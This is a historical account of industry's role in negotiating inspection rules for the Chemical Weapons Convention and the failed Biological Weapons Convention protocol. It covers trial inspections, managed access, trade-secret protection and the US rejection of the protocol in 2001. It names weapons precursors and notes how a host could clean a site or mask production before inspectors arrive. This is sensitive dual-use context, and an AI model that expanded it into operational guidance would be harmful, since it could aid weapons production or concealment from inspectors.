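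In their most far-reaching proposal, made in June 1991, the associations called for every plant in the world able to make chemical weapons or their ingredients to be subject to random inspection, provided that the procedures let companies protect their legitimate business interests. According to Moss, who dates the offer a little earlier, industry officials even endorsed "anytime, anywhere" inspections shortly after the American government had stopped demanding them.

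This was very different from the American association's position in 1987, when it opposed wider checks. It may have concluded that light inspections for everyone would be easier on its members than heavy inspections of their plants alone. The Office of Technology Assessment reported estimates of 200 to 300 American plants above the Schedule 2 reporting threshold, about 1,000 above the Schedule 3 threshold, and at least 10,000 in the residual class. If no plant is counted twice, adding the residual class raises the total from about 1,300 to more than 11,000. For a fixed number of inspections, the average plant's chance of a visit would fall by almost 90 percent. Competitors that made nothing on the schedules would now face the same chance of inspection, both in the United States and in countries with newer industries.

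The proposal also had merit for arms control. Inspectors who visit only plants that declare listed chemicals will struggle to catch a government that makes weapons in a plant that declares none. Many specialty chemical makers work in batches and change products often, so a plant's output last year is a poor guide to what it could make next month.

But the associations were also making an offer on behalf of companies that had hardly heard of the treaty. The United States had roughly 230 custom chemical makers, mostly with fewer than 100 employees. Most small firms and their associations had no time to follow the talks in Geneva. When the American government held seminars on the finished treaty in early 1993, it invited 2,400 companies and 110 came. Even a small chance of inspection would require such firms to learn the rules and keep their records in order.

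In the end, governments accepted a narrower scope for routine inspections than the industry had offered. American negotiators favoured the proposal until they realised that it could open some highly sensitive military sites to routine inspection, because those sites made or stored chemicals that the treaty controlled. They then worked to narrow the definition of a covered plant. Some developing countries also wanted a narrower definition because they feared the effect of inspections on their young chemical industries. American negotiators often cited companies' trade secrets as a reason to limit inspections, but the Office of Technology Assessment judged that military and intelligence secrets had been a much greater problem in the talks.

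The compromise combined wide reporting with limited inspection. Sites that made unlisted organic chemicals above the thresholds had to appear on a list with some basic data. Inspectors could not start visiting them until the fourth year after the treaty took effect, and member states could change that plan in the third. Companies would declare whole sites instead of listing every production unit, and inspectors would concentrate on the relevant plants within a site. The Conference on Disarmament chairman recalled that the apparently technical distinction between a site and a plant had become one of the hardest problems to resolve in the talks.

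The treaty also limits how many inspections a country's Schedule 3 sites and unlisted organic sites can together receive each year. The limit is three plus 5% of the number of such sites the country has declared, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 40 sites could therefore receive five inspections, or one for every eight sites. A country reaches the maximum at 340 sites. If the United States had 11,000 such sites, which is probably too many because one site can contain several plants, fewer than one in 500 would be inspected each year. The associations had wanted to spread the burden more evenly among countries, but under this formula a site in a country with a small industry can face a much higher chance of inspection than one in a country with a large industry.

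### How much of this was industry's work

The associations' requests and the dates of their meetings with the negotiators are well documented. The treaty's coverage also clearly grew after the 1991 offer, and the Office of Technology Assessment treats the growth as a response to that offer. The office credits the Geneva forum with several provisions that limit how intrusive inspections can be and protect company data. Although the office took sole responsibility for its text, its account is not fully independent. Carpenter sat on the study's advisory panel, and the outside reviewers included staff of the American association, DuPont and Dow.

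It is much harder to show that industry chose any particular number. The chairman's note credits the final compromise on industry to the work of an Australian and a Swedish diplomat and to a paper by twelve delegations. Only delegations could put proposals into the draft, so a figure proposed by a company would have reached the text under a government's name. The thresholds of 30 and 200 tons for unlisted chemicals were in the June 1992 draft and remained in the final treaty. They may have come from industry, from government chemists or from bargaining between the two.

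*The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, which the worldwide federation of chemical associations (ICCA) wrote for a 2008 review of the treaty, claims that the industry gave "full and unconditional support" throughout the negotiations. This is hard to reconcile with the conditions that the American association set in 1987 or with the proviso in the 1991 offer. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment wrote that the industry's endorsement was not unconditional. The federation's claim to have contributed to the treaty's annex on confidential information is more believable, since the associations had advised on that subject since the late 1980s.

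The federation also wrote that industry had "always understood" routine inspections as a way to build confidence, not to detect violations. The chairman described them similarly in 1992. But the plan to inspect any capable plant at random made most sense if inspectors might find something, or if governments feared they would. By 2008 the inspectorate had begun to visit plants that made unlisted organic chemicals. Until then, ICCA noted, industry inspections had been concentrated in the countries with the largest chemical production, the imbalance the associations had tried to correct in 1991.

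## Trial inspections and trade secrets in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemical companies warned about the cost of inspections and the risk to trade secrets. Diplomats could not check these warnings from Geneva, so governments and companies held trial inspections to test draft treaty rules at real facilities. By 1993 they had held more than 200, at both government and industrial sites, according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

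CBW Events, an online archive, lists an Australian paper on a trial in the chemical industry as early as June 1986, and Australia (1989) sent the Conference on Disarmament a 23-page report on a national trial inspection. The conference's papers from 1990 include reports from Canada, Yugoslavia and West Germany. West Germany had rehearsed a challenge inspection, and the German Democratic Republic's *Report on the trial challenge inspection in a chemical industry plant* (1990) describes an East German rehearsal. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992) lists further trials in Switzerland and Spain, and an Australian one at a plant in the lower-risk classes. Delegates could therefore compare results from both sides of the Cold War instead of relying on what American companies told them.

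### What the American trials tested

The United States had held seven trials by 1993. Two were simulations, and four took place at commercial chemical plants. The first was in February 1989 at an Akzo plant in West Virginia that made dimethyl methylphosphonate, a commercial chemical that a weapons maker can convert into nerve agents. In March 1990 inspectors visited the Alcolac plant in Baltimore, which made thiodiglycol, and in September 1990 they visited a Monsanto herbicide plant in Luling, Louisiana. Inspectors rehearsed routine inspections at Akzo and Alcolac and a challenge inspection at Monsanto. These inspections included plant briefings, checks of equipment and products, chemical sampling and an audit of records.

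The Alcolac trial covered the whole cycle of a routine inspection. The company filed an initial declaration, and the inspectors made a first visit, drew up an agreement on later ones and then carried out a routine inspection under it. Alcolac kept the sensitive drawings and documents that inspectors would need again in a locked container on the site. The inspectors took away some calculations and sketches for their report, but no confidential plant drawings or operating procedures. The United States (1990) sent the conference a report on the exercise.

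Akzo reported that preparing for its trial inspection took 100 hours of staff time and cost $10,000. Industry representatives doubted that figure because a real inspection, with foreign inspectors, would probably follow different procedures. The Defense Department estimated the cost at $200,000 to $500,000 for large, complex sites with highly secret work, such as factories that make materials for stealth aircraft. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this might be too high, because some of the expense would occur only once, the department had probably overestimated the staff needed, and plants would get better at hosting inspectors. An ordinary chemical plant had little reason to expect costs close to the department's estimate, but a single trial was weak evidence that they would be low.

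The Monsanto trial included a test of industrial espionage. A Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know the Luling plant joined the inspection team with instructions to learn as much about its secrets as possible. By looking at the equipment and reading plant records, the engineer worked out enough about the production process to save a competitor significant time and money. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this might be a worst case, because the engineer had two and a half days, no inspection duties, and less supervision than the rest of the team. The result still confirmed that the companies' fear had some basis, and the obvious remedies were to escort inspectors closely and limit their access to records.

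The trials were a poorer test of whether inspectors would detect cheating, because companies that volunteer their plants are unlikely to be making nerve gas. Corrosion-resistant reactors and special containment can reveal a weapons plant, but a government that cares little about its workers' safety can use ordinary equipment and replace it when it corrodes. Chemical analysis can detect tiny traces on a wall or in a waste pipe, but it may be inconclusive if staff have cleaned the production line or since used it to make a closely related product. For example, making the pesticide methyl parathion can mask earlier production of sarin. If the results are inconclusive, the treaty lets inspectors send samples to an outside laboratory.

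Few clauses of the treaty can be matched to a particular trial. The best-documented link is to British trials. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes four at military sites, in which inspectors saw a random selection of the places they wanted to see. Britain concluded that this worked even where nuclear weapons were stored. The final treaty lists random selection among the methods a host may use to protect sensitive sites. Several trial reports also stressed that secrets were easier to protect when inspectors and plant staff cooperated. Greco took this as a reason to choose plants for inspection at random, so that a visit would not look like an accusation.

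### Managed access, step by step

Managed access means negotiated limits on what inspectors may see, with a duty to answer their questions by other means. It matters most in challenge inspections, which can take place anywhere on a member state's territory. (Negotiators later borrowed the idea for the biological weapons talks.)

The treaty's 41-member Executive Council can reject a request for a challenge inspection within 12 hours if it finds the request "frivolous, abusive, or beyond the scope" of the treaty. States with large chemical industries have extra weight on the council, so they are well placed to oppose a request that looks like spying.

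If the request stands, the inspectors reach an undeclared site within 48 hours of the notice to the host government. The host can then keep them outside for up to 72 hours while the two sides negotiate access, so up to five days may pass between notice and entry. During the negotiation, the inspectors may watch the exits and check departing vehicles. This makes it harder to drive evidence away, but someone inside could still wash out a reactor.

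Meanwhile the staff can prepare by removing papers, logging off computers and covering equipment or control panels. A piece of tape over a gauge may hide a secret process temperature as well as a costly shroud would. The host can ask the inspectors to choose only a certain number of buildings to enter, and in exceptional cases can admit only individual inspectors to a sensitive area. It can also limit sample tests to chemicals on the treaty's lists and their breakdown products.

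A host that withholds access must still try to resolve the suspicion. It might offer extra records, or let inspectors walk through the area after staff cover the sensitive equipment. Inspectors who remain unsatisfied can report that. They have 84 hours on the site unless the host agrees to more. Before they leave, they show the host a preliminary report and discuss any remaining concerns.

Military secrecy shaped these rules more than trade secrets did. The Office of Technology Assessment judged military secrecy the greater problem in the talks and thought it mattered most in challenge inspections of military and intelligence sites. By 1991 some American officials wanted a limited right to refuse such inspections, mainly, according to Greco, to protect military secrets. Managed access allowed governments to accept inspections without a right of refusal. American negotiators also obtained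 a clause that lets a host take account of its constitutional rules on property and searches.

Industry had a clearer influence on routine inspections. Chemical companies strongly supported facility agreements, which settle in advance where inspectors may go, which records they may read and where they may take samples. Sweden proposed dropping these agreements because they were expensive. It added that the inspectorate would then not need to store detailed information about each plant, which would also help secrecy. The final treaty requires agreements for Schedule 2 plants, unless the inspectorate and the government both waive them, and makes them optional for plants in the lower-risk classes. Industry also obtained the right to ask that samples be analysed on site and only for the presence or absence of controlled chemicals.

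### An inspection that protects a secret catalyst

A plant might declare that it made 40 metric tons of thiodiglycol last year using a secret catalyst. Inspectors want to know whether it turned any of the thiodiglycol into mustard gas, or made more than it declared and sent the excess elsewhere. The most informative sample might come from the middle of the reaction, but that mixture contains the catalyst.

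The company refuses that sample and instead offers one sample of the raw materials and one of the finished product, as the Office of Technology Assessment suggested for such cases. The inspectors also take swabs from pipes and vessels connected to the reactor. They analyse everything on site, with equipment that shows only whether listed chemicals are present. Thiodiglycol is usually a sign of mustard, because mustard leaves it behind after reacting with water, but it can't serve as one here because the plant is full of it. The inspectors therefore look for mustard itself, and for hydrochloric acid or another source of the chlorine needed to make it.

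Inspectors check for undeclared production by comparing a plant's declared output with the raw materials it used. Two molecules of ethylene oxide and one of hydrogen sulfide make one molecule of thiodiglycol. Ethylene oxide supplies about 72% of the product's weight, so a plant that declares 40 tons of thiodiglycol must have used at least 28.8 tons of ethylene oxide. If the records show that it used 30 tons, it could have made at most 41.6 tons of thiodiglycol, and ordinary losses could explain the difference. If it used 45 tons, it could have made about 62, and the company would have to account for the other 22.

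The inspectors can do this without learning what the catalyst is. But they do learn that the plant turns about 96% of its ethylene oxide into product, and companies regard such yields as sensitive too. This is one reason companies prefer inspectors to start with a visual check and samples, and to see the records only if doubts remain. The calculation also depends on honest records. A plant that hid its purchases of ethylene oxide could also hide the extra thiodiglycol, unless the inspectors found it in a tank or a supplier's figures revealed the purchases.

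### What happens to the data afterwards

France proposed a separate annex on confidential information in 1989, and the Office of Technology Assessment says that its contents were a response to suggestions from the world chemical industry. The inspectorate may demand only the minimum information it needs. Staff may see confidential data only if their work requires it, and where possible they see it in a form that does not identify the plant. They sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave. Inspectors cannot take part in challenge inspections of chemical plants in their home countries.

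Carnahan's *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution* describes a draft scheme, added to the negotiating text in August 1989, that sorted information into four levels. The lowest was open to the public, the next to member governments, and the third only to the inspectorate. The most sensitive material, such as plant blueprints, could not leave the inspected premises. Alcolac's locked container was in effect a test of this last rule seven months later.

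Punishment is the weakest part of the system. The inspectorate can dismiss a dishonest inspector but cannot impose criminal penalties, and Carnahan doubted that losing a job would deter someone who stood to earn enough from a stolen process. The agency's head can lift an inspector's immunity from prosecution, but if immunity were lifted too readily, a government with something to hide could threaten honest inspectors with false charges of spying. Prosecution also requires the inspector to be within reach of a government willing to bring charges.

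A company whose secret leaks has little hope of compensation, because the annex frees the inspectorate from liability for its staff's breaches. The first sign of a theft may be a foreign competitor selling the same product more cheaply months later. By then it would be very hard to prove which member of a multinational team was responsible, or even that the inspection was the source. As a useful precaution, governments can reject any inspector on the agency's list in advance. An objection takes 30 days to come into effect, so that nobody can use it to delay a visit already planned.

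The record of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offered some reassurance. Western European and Japanese companies had had similar worries about it, but by 1993 no member state or plant operator had accused it of leaking trade secrets. The American chemical association concluded that the new chemical weapons agency had "a reasonable likelihood" of doing as well. Greco also concluded from the IAEA's experience that too much secrecy can hide the information that gives other states confidence in a treaty.

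### The Senate debate of 1997

When the treaty reached the US Senate, supporters and opponents argued about its effect on business. Fred Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, testified in April 1997 that the industry had initially shared many of the critics' concerns, had helped write the inspection rules and had put them through "live-fire tests over and over again". *Industry, business support CWC* (White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997) lists other supporters, including the associations of drug makers, biotechnology firms, pesticide makers and smaller chemical manufacturers. Opponents had claimed the support of the National Federation of Independent Business, the main small-business lobby, which called that claim "100% incorrect".

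The White House group overstated the evidence from the trials. It credited the association with "seven full-fledged trial inspections at chemical facilities", but the Office of Technology Assessment had counted seven American trials in all, including the two simulations. The industry also had a commercial reason to want ratification. The treaty restricts chemical trade with states that stay out, and the association estimated that American companies would have $500 million to $600 million in annual trade at risk if the United States did not ratify.

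Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, led the opposition. In the committee's hearing record, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), he objected that the association spoke for only 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 and perhaps 8,000. He also warned of inspectors from Iran and China searching company records. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary, had told the committee that large companies could cope with the new rules far better than small ones, and that the rules would help keep small competitors out of the market.

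Joseph Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that about 2,000 companies would have duties under the treaty, and that 90% of them would only have to fill out a short form. He counted fewer than 35 American sites under Schedule 2 and about 100 under Schedule 3, both far below the 1993 estimates. Some of the difference in the overall total came from exemptions that member states were about to confirm, such as those for polymer makers. Biden also said that inspectors would need a warrant wherever a company refused them entry. The opponents seem to have relied on old estimates of the number of firms. Rumsfeld's point about small companies was sounder, since the Office of Technology Assessment had also expected the paperwork to burden small companies more.

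Opponents also cited the trials. In *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the National Center for Public Policy Research warned that companies stood to lose confidential information "if the experience with U. S. government-sponsored trial inspections is any guide", but gave no details. The best support for the claim is the Monsanto trial, which showed that a skilled visitor could learn valuable information. But that visitor had far more freedom than the treaty would give an inspector, so the trial cannot show that real inspections would leak secrets at the same rate.

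The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. Industry's support probably mattered, because opponents could not easily claim to be defending the companies most affected. It did not settle the argument over sovereignty. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Smithson, 1998) reports that both houses of Congress then passed language allowing the president to refuse a challenge inspection on security grounds, and that the Senate barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country. Both exemptions became American law in 1998, although the chemical industry, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had all accepted the treaty without them. Smithson warned that other countries would copy the exemptions, which would weaken inspections everywhere.

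### Inspections since 1997

In their first six months, inspectors completed more than 85 inspections in 20 countries, nearly all at weapons sites or at facilities making small amounts of highly toxic chemicals for permitted purposes. They then began visiting ordinary chemical companies. According to the Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, inspectors spent two days in 1998 at an Australian plant that made a Schedule 3 chemical. They confirmed that its activities matched its declarations and that it had no Schedule 1 chemicals. The inspectorate, the government and the operator all agreed that the plant did not need a facility agreement.

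Inspections seem to be less of a burden than the industry had feared. The Office of Technology Assessment expected teams of 6 to 10 people, but *Chemical Weapons Inspection*, a guide for companies from the Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, says two or three inspectors usually come. Government officials go with them and help protect the company's information. The department's early account, *Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in Australia*, lists five inspections at commercial sites, in a country where about 60 facilities had to report. Some of those facilities belonged to foam and fabric makers that used flame retardants on the treaty's lists and probably did not think of themselves as chemical companies.

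By 2023, industry's complaints had changed. In its *ICCA Statement in the Fifth CWC Review Conference* (2023), the International Council of Chemical Associations still supported the treaty but objected that inspectors returned too often to plants with good records, and asked them to favour countries that had not hosted an inspection for a long time. It did not mention leaks of trade secrets. Companies may not discover a theft, or may prefer to keep it quiet, but the federation would probably have raised leaks if they had been common.

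The federation's other complaint concerned "transfer discrepancies", which arise when the exporting and importing countries report different figures for the same chemical. Most probably result from different reporting habits, but a diverted shipment could produce the same discrepancy. The federation hoped that digital records tracking a chemical along the supply chain would help. A state with a serious suspicion can request a challenge inspection. Governments and companies have rehearsed managed access at suspected sites many times, but no state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

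## Drug companies' resistance to inspections in the Biological Weapons Convention protocol talks

American drug companies tried to keep most inspections out of an agreement on biological weapons, although American chemical manufacturers had helped write inspection rules for a similar agreement on chemical weapons and then lobbied for them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons, but it has no inspectors and requires no declarations. According to Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues in *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, many governments thought at the time that such weapons had little military value. The Soviet Union then ran a huge secret programme in breach of the convention, and Iraq put biological agents into bombs and missile warheads before the 1991 Gulf War.

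In 1991 the member states asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether it was technically possible to check compliance. Over two years the experts assessed 21 measures, including declarations, and concluded that some could strengthen the convention. A special conference in September 1994 then created the Ad Hoc Group, open to all member states, to negotiate a legally binding addition called a protocol. Its mandate, which Dando quotes in *The Strengthened BTWC Protocol*, called for measures that would protect "sensitive commercial proprietary information and legitimate national security needs" and avoid harm to research and industry. Drug companies and defence ministries therefore both had a promise they could cite before the talks began in January 1995.

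### What the draft would have required

Negotiators faced a harder problem with biological weapons than they had with chemical ones. According to *Strengthening the BWC* (Tucker, 1998), a few kilograms of dried anthrax bacteria are enough for an effective weapon, and a 50-litre fermenter could produce an arsenal within weeks. Companies use the same kind of equipment to make vaccines, antibiotics, beer and yoghurt. A maker of botulinum vaccine grows a large quantity of the toxin and makes it harmless only late in the process, so for a while a legitimate vaccine plant holds the same material as a weapons plant.

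The draft protocol began with annual declarations. In the July 1998 version, much of which was still in brackets, the sites that might have to declare included vaccine plants, maximum-containment laboratories and sites that worked with listed germs or toxins. Other producers might have to declare if their fermenters exceeded a certain size, such as 300 litres, but plants that made only food, drink, soap or fertiliser were exempt. Many questions on the proposed form needed only a yes or no, and others needed only a range instead of an exact figure. Dando expected tens of declared sites in a typical country and between 1,600 and 3,200 worldwide, based on several governments' surveys of their own industries.

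The draft also provided for non-challenge visits, which involve no accusation. Random visits would check that declarations were accurate, and clarification visits would resolve apparent errors or omissions in them. A team of at most four or six people would stay for up to 48 hours. It could obtain samples only if the plant offered them, and the plant's staff would take them. Managed access would apply throughout, under rules much like those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Dando assumed about 80 visits a year to sites outside the biodefence programmes. At that rate, inspectors would visit the average declared site once every 20 to 40 years.

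Finally, a state that suspected another of a violation could request a challenge investigation at any site, declared or not. Nearly every delegation accepted the need for these investigations, but delegations disagreed over who could stop one and whether the protocol needed the random visits at all.

Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA, gave the main argument for random visits. A government that wants to make germ weapons would ideally hide the work inside a legitimate plant, which gives it a reason to buy the equipment. If inspectors might visit the plant, the government has to move the work to a secret site, where it must conceal the whole activity and not just its purpose. This reasoning is sensible, but it leaves open how likely a visit must be before a government changes its plans. A government might accept the risk if the chance of a visit were between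 2.5% and 5% a year, a rate that would be a small burden for an honest company.

### What PhRMA accepted and what it opposed

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA) represented the largest American drug companies. In May 1996 its executive committee endorsed the convention's aims and agreed that a protocol could help reduce the threat of biological weapons. PhRMA's white paper then accepted on-site inspections only in response to an alleged violation, which ruled out random and clarification visits. PhRMA believed that visits to declared sites would probably neither detect nor deter cheating, and would cost the companies money, expose their secrets and harm their public image.

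The association attached conditions even to challenge inspections. Three-quarters of the protocol's executive council would have to vote for an inspection, on the basis of probable cause. Managed access would apply, and the inspected plant would make the final decision on which information was proprietary. The inspected state would also have to approve each inspector.

The voting rule could have decided whether any investigation took place. PhRMA's "green-light" rule, as delegates called it, would have required 30 votes on a 40-member council to start an investigation, so 11 states could have prevented one by voting against it or abstaining. Under the "red-light" rule that other states proposed, an investigation would have gone ahead unless three-quarters of the council voted to stop it, so 11 supporters would have been enough to let it proceed. PhRMA reasoned that nobody would find probable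 cause at a legitimate company. It may have been right, but its rule would also have protected any government that sat on the council and had ten reliable allies there.

Drug companies had more reason than chemical companies to worry about inspections. Roger Majak, the Commerce Department official responsible for the industry side, explained why in testimony printed in the House Committee on Government Reform's *The Biological Weapon Convention* (2001). A chemical plant's secret is often a catalyst or a technique that staff can keep from inspectors fairly easily. A biological plant's secret may be the genes of a living organism, and anyone who obtained a sample could grow as much of it as they liked. Tucker reports that the DNA sequences in the microbe that produces human insulin were valued at more than $1 billion. Majak concluded that taking samples was "out of the question".

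Majak also thought that inspectors could not compare a plant's raw materials with its output, as they can for thiodiglycol, because microbes grow and reproduce. But in Iraq, UN inspectors found that the government could not account for 17 tons of imported growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, which was strong evidence of large-scale weapons production. Records of raw materials can therefore reveal a big programme, though probably not a small one.

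PhRMA also feared for its members' reputations. Many dangerous microbes occur in nature, so traces of one may have an innocent explanation, but a drug company that the public associates with germ warfare could lose business before it clears its name. In a July 1998 position paper, quoted in BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011*, the association warned that regulatory costs would raise the price of medicines.

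The draft largely addressed the worry about stolen strains by letting a plant refuse to give samples. PhRMA's answer to the worry about reputations was less convincing. It wanted inspections only after an accusation and a vote, so every inspection would have shown publicly that most of the council found grounds for suspicion. Such inspections would have been very rare, but each would have harmed the company's reputation more than a random visit, which implies nothing about the company.

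### The Russian visit to Pfizer

Drug companies had become less willing to accept international inspectors after a Russian delegation visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana in February 1994, a visit that the State Department coordinated and handled poorly. It followed a September 1992 agreement by Russia, Britain and the United States to open sites to one another, mainly to settle doubts about whether the former Soviet programme had ended. Russian officials kept the British and American teams out of suspicious areas, and by early 1994 both teams were frustrated.

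The Pfizer visit is weak evidence of how the protocol would have worked. The Russian visitors represented a rival government and came under an exchange that was already breaking down. The protocol's inspectors would have been permanent staff of an international body, with written limits on what they could do. Dando noted that many of the industry's objections dated from before the draft contained those limits. But the companies had also learned that their own government might not protect them well, and a treaty clause could not change that.

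The U.S. government then did little to regain the drug companies' trust. For three years American agencies could not agree on a position. The departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce wanted fewer inspections, while the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates policy for the president, wanted more. In September 1997 PhRMA representatives met the council's staff and insisted on a position that would protect the companies' secrets. The White House announced its position in January 1998 without consulting them.

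PhRMA obtained part of what it wanted. The United States now opposed random visits and supported a green-light rule, though one requiring only a simple majority (21 votes on a council of 40). It also proposed clarification visits that a host could not refuse. Gillian Woollett, the association's spokeswoman, objected that hostile states could use these visits to harass companies or spy on them, and wanted the requesting state to show a legitimate case first. Tucker contrasts this dispute with the chemical talks, in which the American delegation had sought the industry's advice from 1978, and warns that it could prevent the protocol's ratification in the Senate.

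### The joint paper of August 2000

By 2000 the drug association and some of its critics agreed on a good deal. The paper by Klotz and colleagues had seven authors. Three, including employees of Merck and Glaxo Wellcome, came from PhRMA's subcommittee on the subject. The other four came from a working group of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which supported a strong protocol. Both organisations now endorsed annual declarations and challenge investigations, though they differed on details, and wanted managed access to apply to all on-site activity.

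Most of the joint proposals concerned the American law that would carry out the protocol. Site managers, not government officials, would decide what inspectors could see at private plants, within constitutional and security limits. A company would help prepare any declaration about its site and would have to approve it before the government sent it abroad. The government would announce the names of proposed inspectors and ask companies for comments. Everyone on a visit would sign a confidentiality agreement based on the standard terms companies use with each other. The proposals recommended that Congress write this law before ratification to ease the industry's concerns and encourage it to support the protocol.

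The FAS and PhRMA still disagreed about non-challenge visits. The FAS called them essential, while PhRMA thought their value did not justify the risk to secrets and reputations, whether the visits were random or for clarification. The industry had shifted its position on declarations, and the two groups had shown that much of the argument about confidentiality could be resolved domestically, but PhRMA continued to oppose the only inspections a typical drug plant was likely to receive.

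The trade association PhRMA was also reluctant to argue its case in public at this stage. It declined to appear at a House subcommittee hearing on the protocol in September 2000, and the chairman, Christopher Shays, complained of its "timidity".

### What trial visits showed

Countries other than the United States, most of them American allies, had meanwhile held trials of the visits that PhRMA opposed. In the mid-2001 article *Allergic Reaction*, Rosenberg counts twelve that they had reported to the negotiators. Half involved more than one country or had foreign observers. According to Rosenberg, who chaired the FAS working group and co-wrote the joint paper, every trial found that non-challenge visits would strengthen the convention and increase confidence in compliance, and that a plant could protect its confidential information.

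Twelve trials with the same result provide some useful evidence, particularly on whether visits are practical. A rehearsal can show whether 48 hours is long enough, whether the declaration form makes sense at a real plant, and whether inspectors can still do their job when a control panel is covered. The trials are weaker evidence on detection, because governments presumably chose sites that had nothing to hide, and visiting such a site cannot show whether inspectors would have noticed a violation elsewhere. A visit by a polite team from a friendly country also reveals little about the risk of theft. The trial at Monsanto's herbicide plant had been a harder test because an engineer had orders to steal what he could. Most of the countries that reported trials also wanted visits in the protocol. Rosenberg wrote that any new American trials would need foreign participants and special care to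 show a lack of bias, and the same standard would exclude about half of the twelve.

The Pentagon held a trial at an American vaccine plant in October 1995, but the United States submitted no official report of any trial to the talks. Susan Koch, a Defense Department official, told the House subcommittee only that the trial had "underscored" the unique challenges of advanced biological technology with both civilian and military uses. By then Congress had passed a law requiring a series of trials at American sites, and the Pentagon hoped to hold the first of these in late 2000 or early 2001.

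Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention gave some indication of the costs and leaks to expect from inspections under a biological weapons protocol. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, visited the first seven American companies to be inspected. The companies had screened documents and covered equipment, and all seven were satisfied that they had kept their secrets. None thought the inspection had brought bad publicity. Those that reported their costs gave figures between about $6,000 and $107,000, though they had calculated them in different ways. Jack Brock, who presented the results, stressed how small the sample was. These were the kind of visits by foreign inspectors that companies had feared, but none tested the protection of a living strain.

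### Why the United States rejected the protocol

At the end of March 2001, Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian diplomat who chaired the talks, issued a 218-page compromise text. On 25 July, Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the text "even with changes". *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (International Information Programs, 2001), a State Department release, contains his full speech.

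Mahley spent the most time on detection. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and they changed too often for any list to stay accurate. The protocol would cover a nearly arbitrary selection of them, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those. Mahley called this "twice-removed randomness" and added that most visits would take place in the countries least likely to cheat. Even the most intrusive inspections imaginable would not give useful results, because almost any sizable biological site could make weapons.

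The objection about trade secrets had shifted from stolen microbes to what inspectors could infer from a visit. Mahley argued that an inspector could learn a company's market size and profits from the capacity of its plant, and its production methods from the layout. The company could cover its equipment, but it could not be sure what a visitor had inferred, and a competitor or hostile state might treat the covering as grounds for suspicion. Mahley also quoted another delegation, which had said that week that only a few advanced countries cared about commercial secrets and that the final text should not mention such secrets. That remark gave the companies a fair reason to wonder how carefully some governments would respect the safeguards.

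The US government also had two objections of its own. The United States had the largest biodefence programme that any participant had described, and Mahley said it therefore had more national security interests at risk than anyone else. The government also feared for its export controls on dangerous germs and equipment, because several developing countries wanted to abolish such controls among members of the protocol.

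Supporters of the text had answers to most of these objections. Rosenberg pointed out that the protocol was not designed to catch every cheat. Mahley had made the same point to Congress in September 2000, when he described the American aim as greater openness about sites that a government could misuse. On trade secrets, the text exempted most drug plants from declaration and gave the host control over access. Many drug plants already fell under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because companies make most medicines by chemical means. The plants also admitted inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration and from countries that imported their products. The comparison with drug regulators is imperfect, because a company accepts their inspections in order to sell its medicines and would get no such benefit from a weapons inspection.

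Rosenberg replied that the United States had caused some of the weaknesses it complained about. It had insisted on loopholes for biodefence sites and had come to oppose declarations from production plants other than those making vaccines. It was also responsible for the ban on sampling during visits, and had reduced the visits' stated purpose from "confirming the accuracy of declarations" to "increasing confidence in the consistency of declarations". It then rejected the text for covering too few sites and proving too little. The biodefence loopholes had nothing to do with the drug industry, but the ban on sampling and the narrow list of plants matched what the industry wanted, and each made it easier to argue that visits were not worth having.

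BioCentury's *Bush revisits biowarfare treaty* (2001), a report in the biotechnology trade press, said that drug companies' fear of industrial espionage had prompted President George W. Bush to withdraw. The American position in the final months does not fit this explanation well. If trade secrets had been decisive, the government could have asked for stronger safeguards, but Mahley said that no changes would be enough. Ten months earlier, he had told Congress that the effect on American companies "should be manageable". According to Rosenberg, industry groups were avoiding any position on the chairman's text by mid-2001. Rosenberg suspected officials of encouraging the industry's complaints and using them as a "shield" for concerns they preferred not to state.

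One such concern may have been secret research on defences against germ weapons. Both the Pentagon and the CIA had projects that inspections might have exposed, so they had a motive to oppose the protocol whatever the drug companies thought. The Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (2001) argued that secrecy was more dangerous than openness, because other states would generally be reassured if a government routinely declared the location and nature of its biodefence work, but could be alarmed if the same facts first appeared in a press leak. Biodefence was certainly part of the reason for the rejection, since Mahley said so. It is harder to tell whether that reason would have been enough by itself, because the text already exempted many defence sites and Koch had told Congress in 2000 that the American negotiating position protected the rest.

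The oldest objection was that inspections might not detect cheating. American officials had raised it since 1995, and Tucker found in 1998 that the Pentagon considered the convention essentially impossible to verify. In *US Jeopardises BWC Protocol*, Rissanen (2001) reports that Owen Sheaks, a State Department official, testified that a cheat could clean up a declared site before a visit or hide the work elsewhere, and that only national intelligence could uncover illegal programmes. These doubts were probably sincere, but American negotiators had worked on the text for six years despite them, so they do not by themselves explain why the government gave up in 2001.

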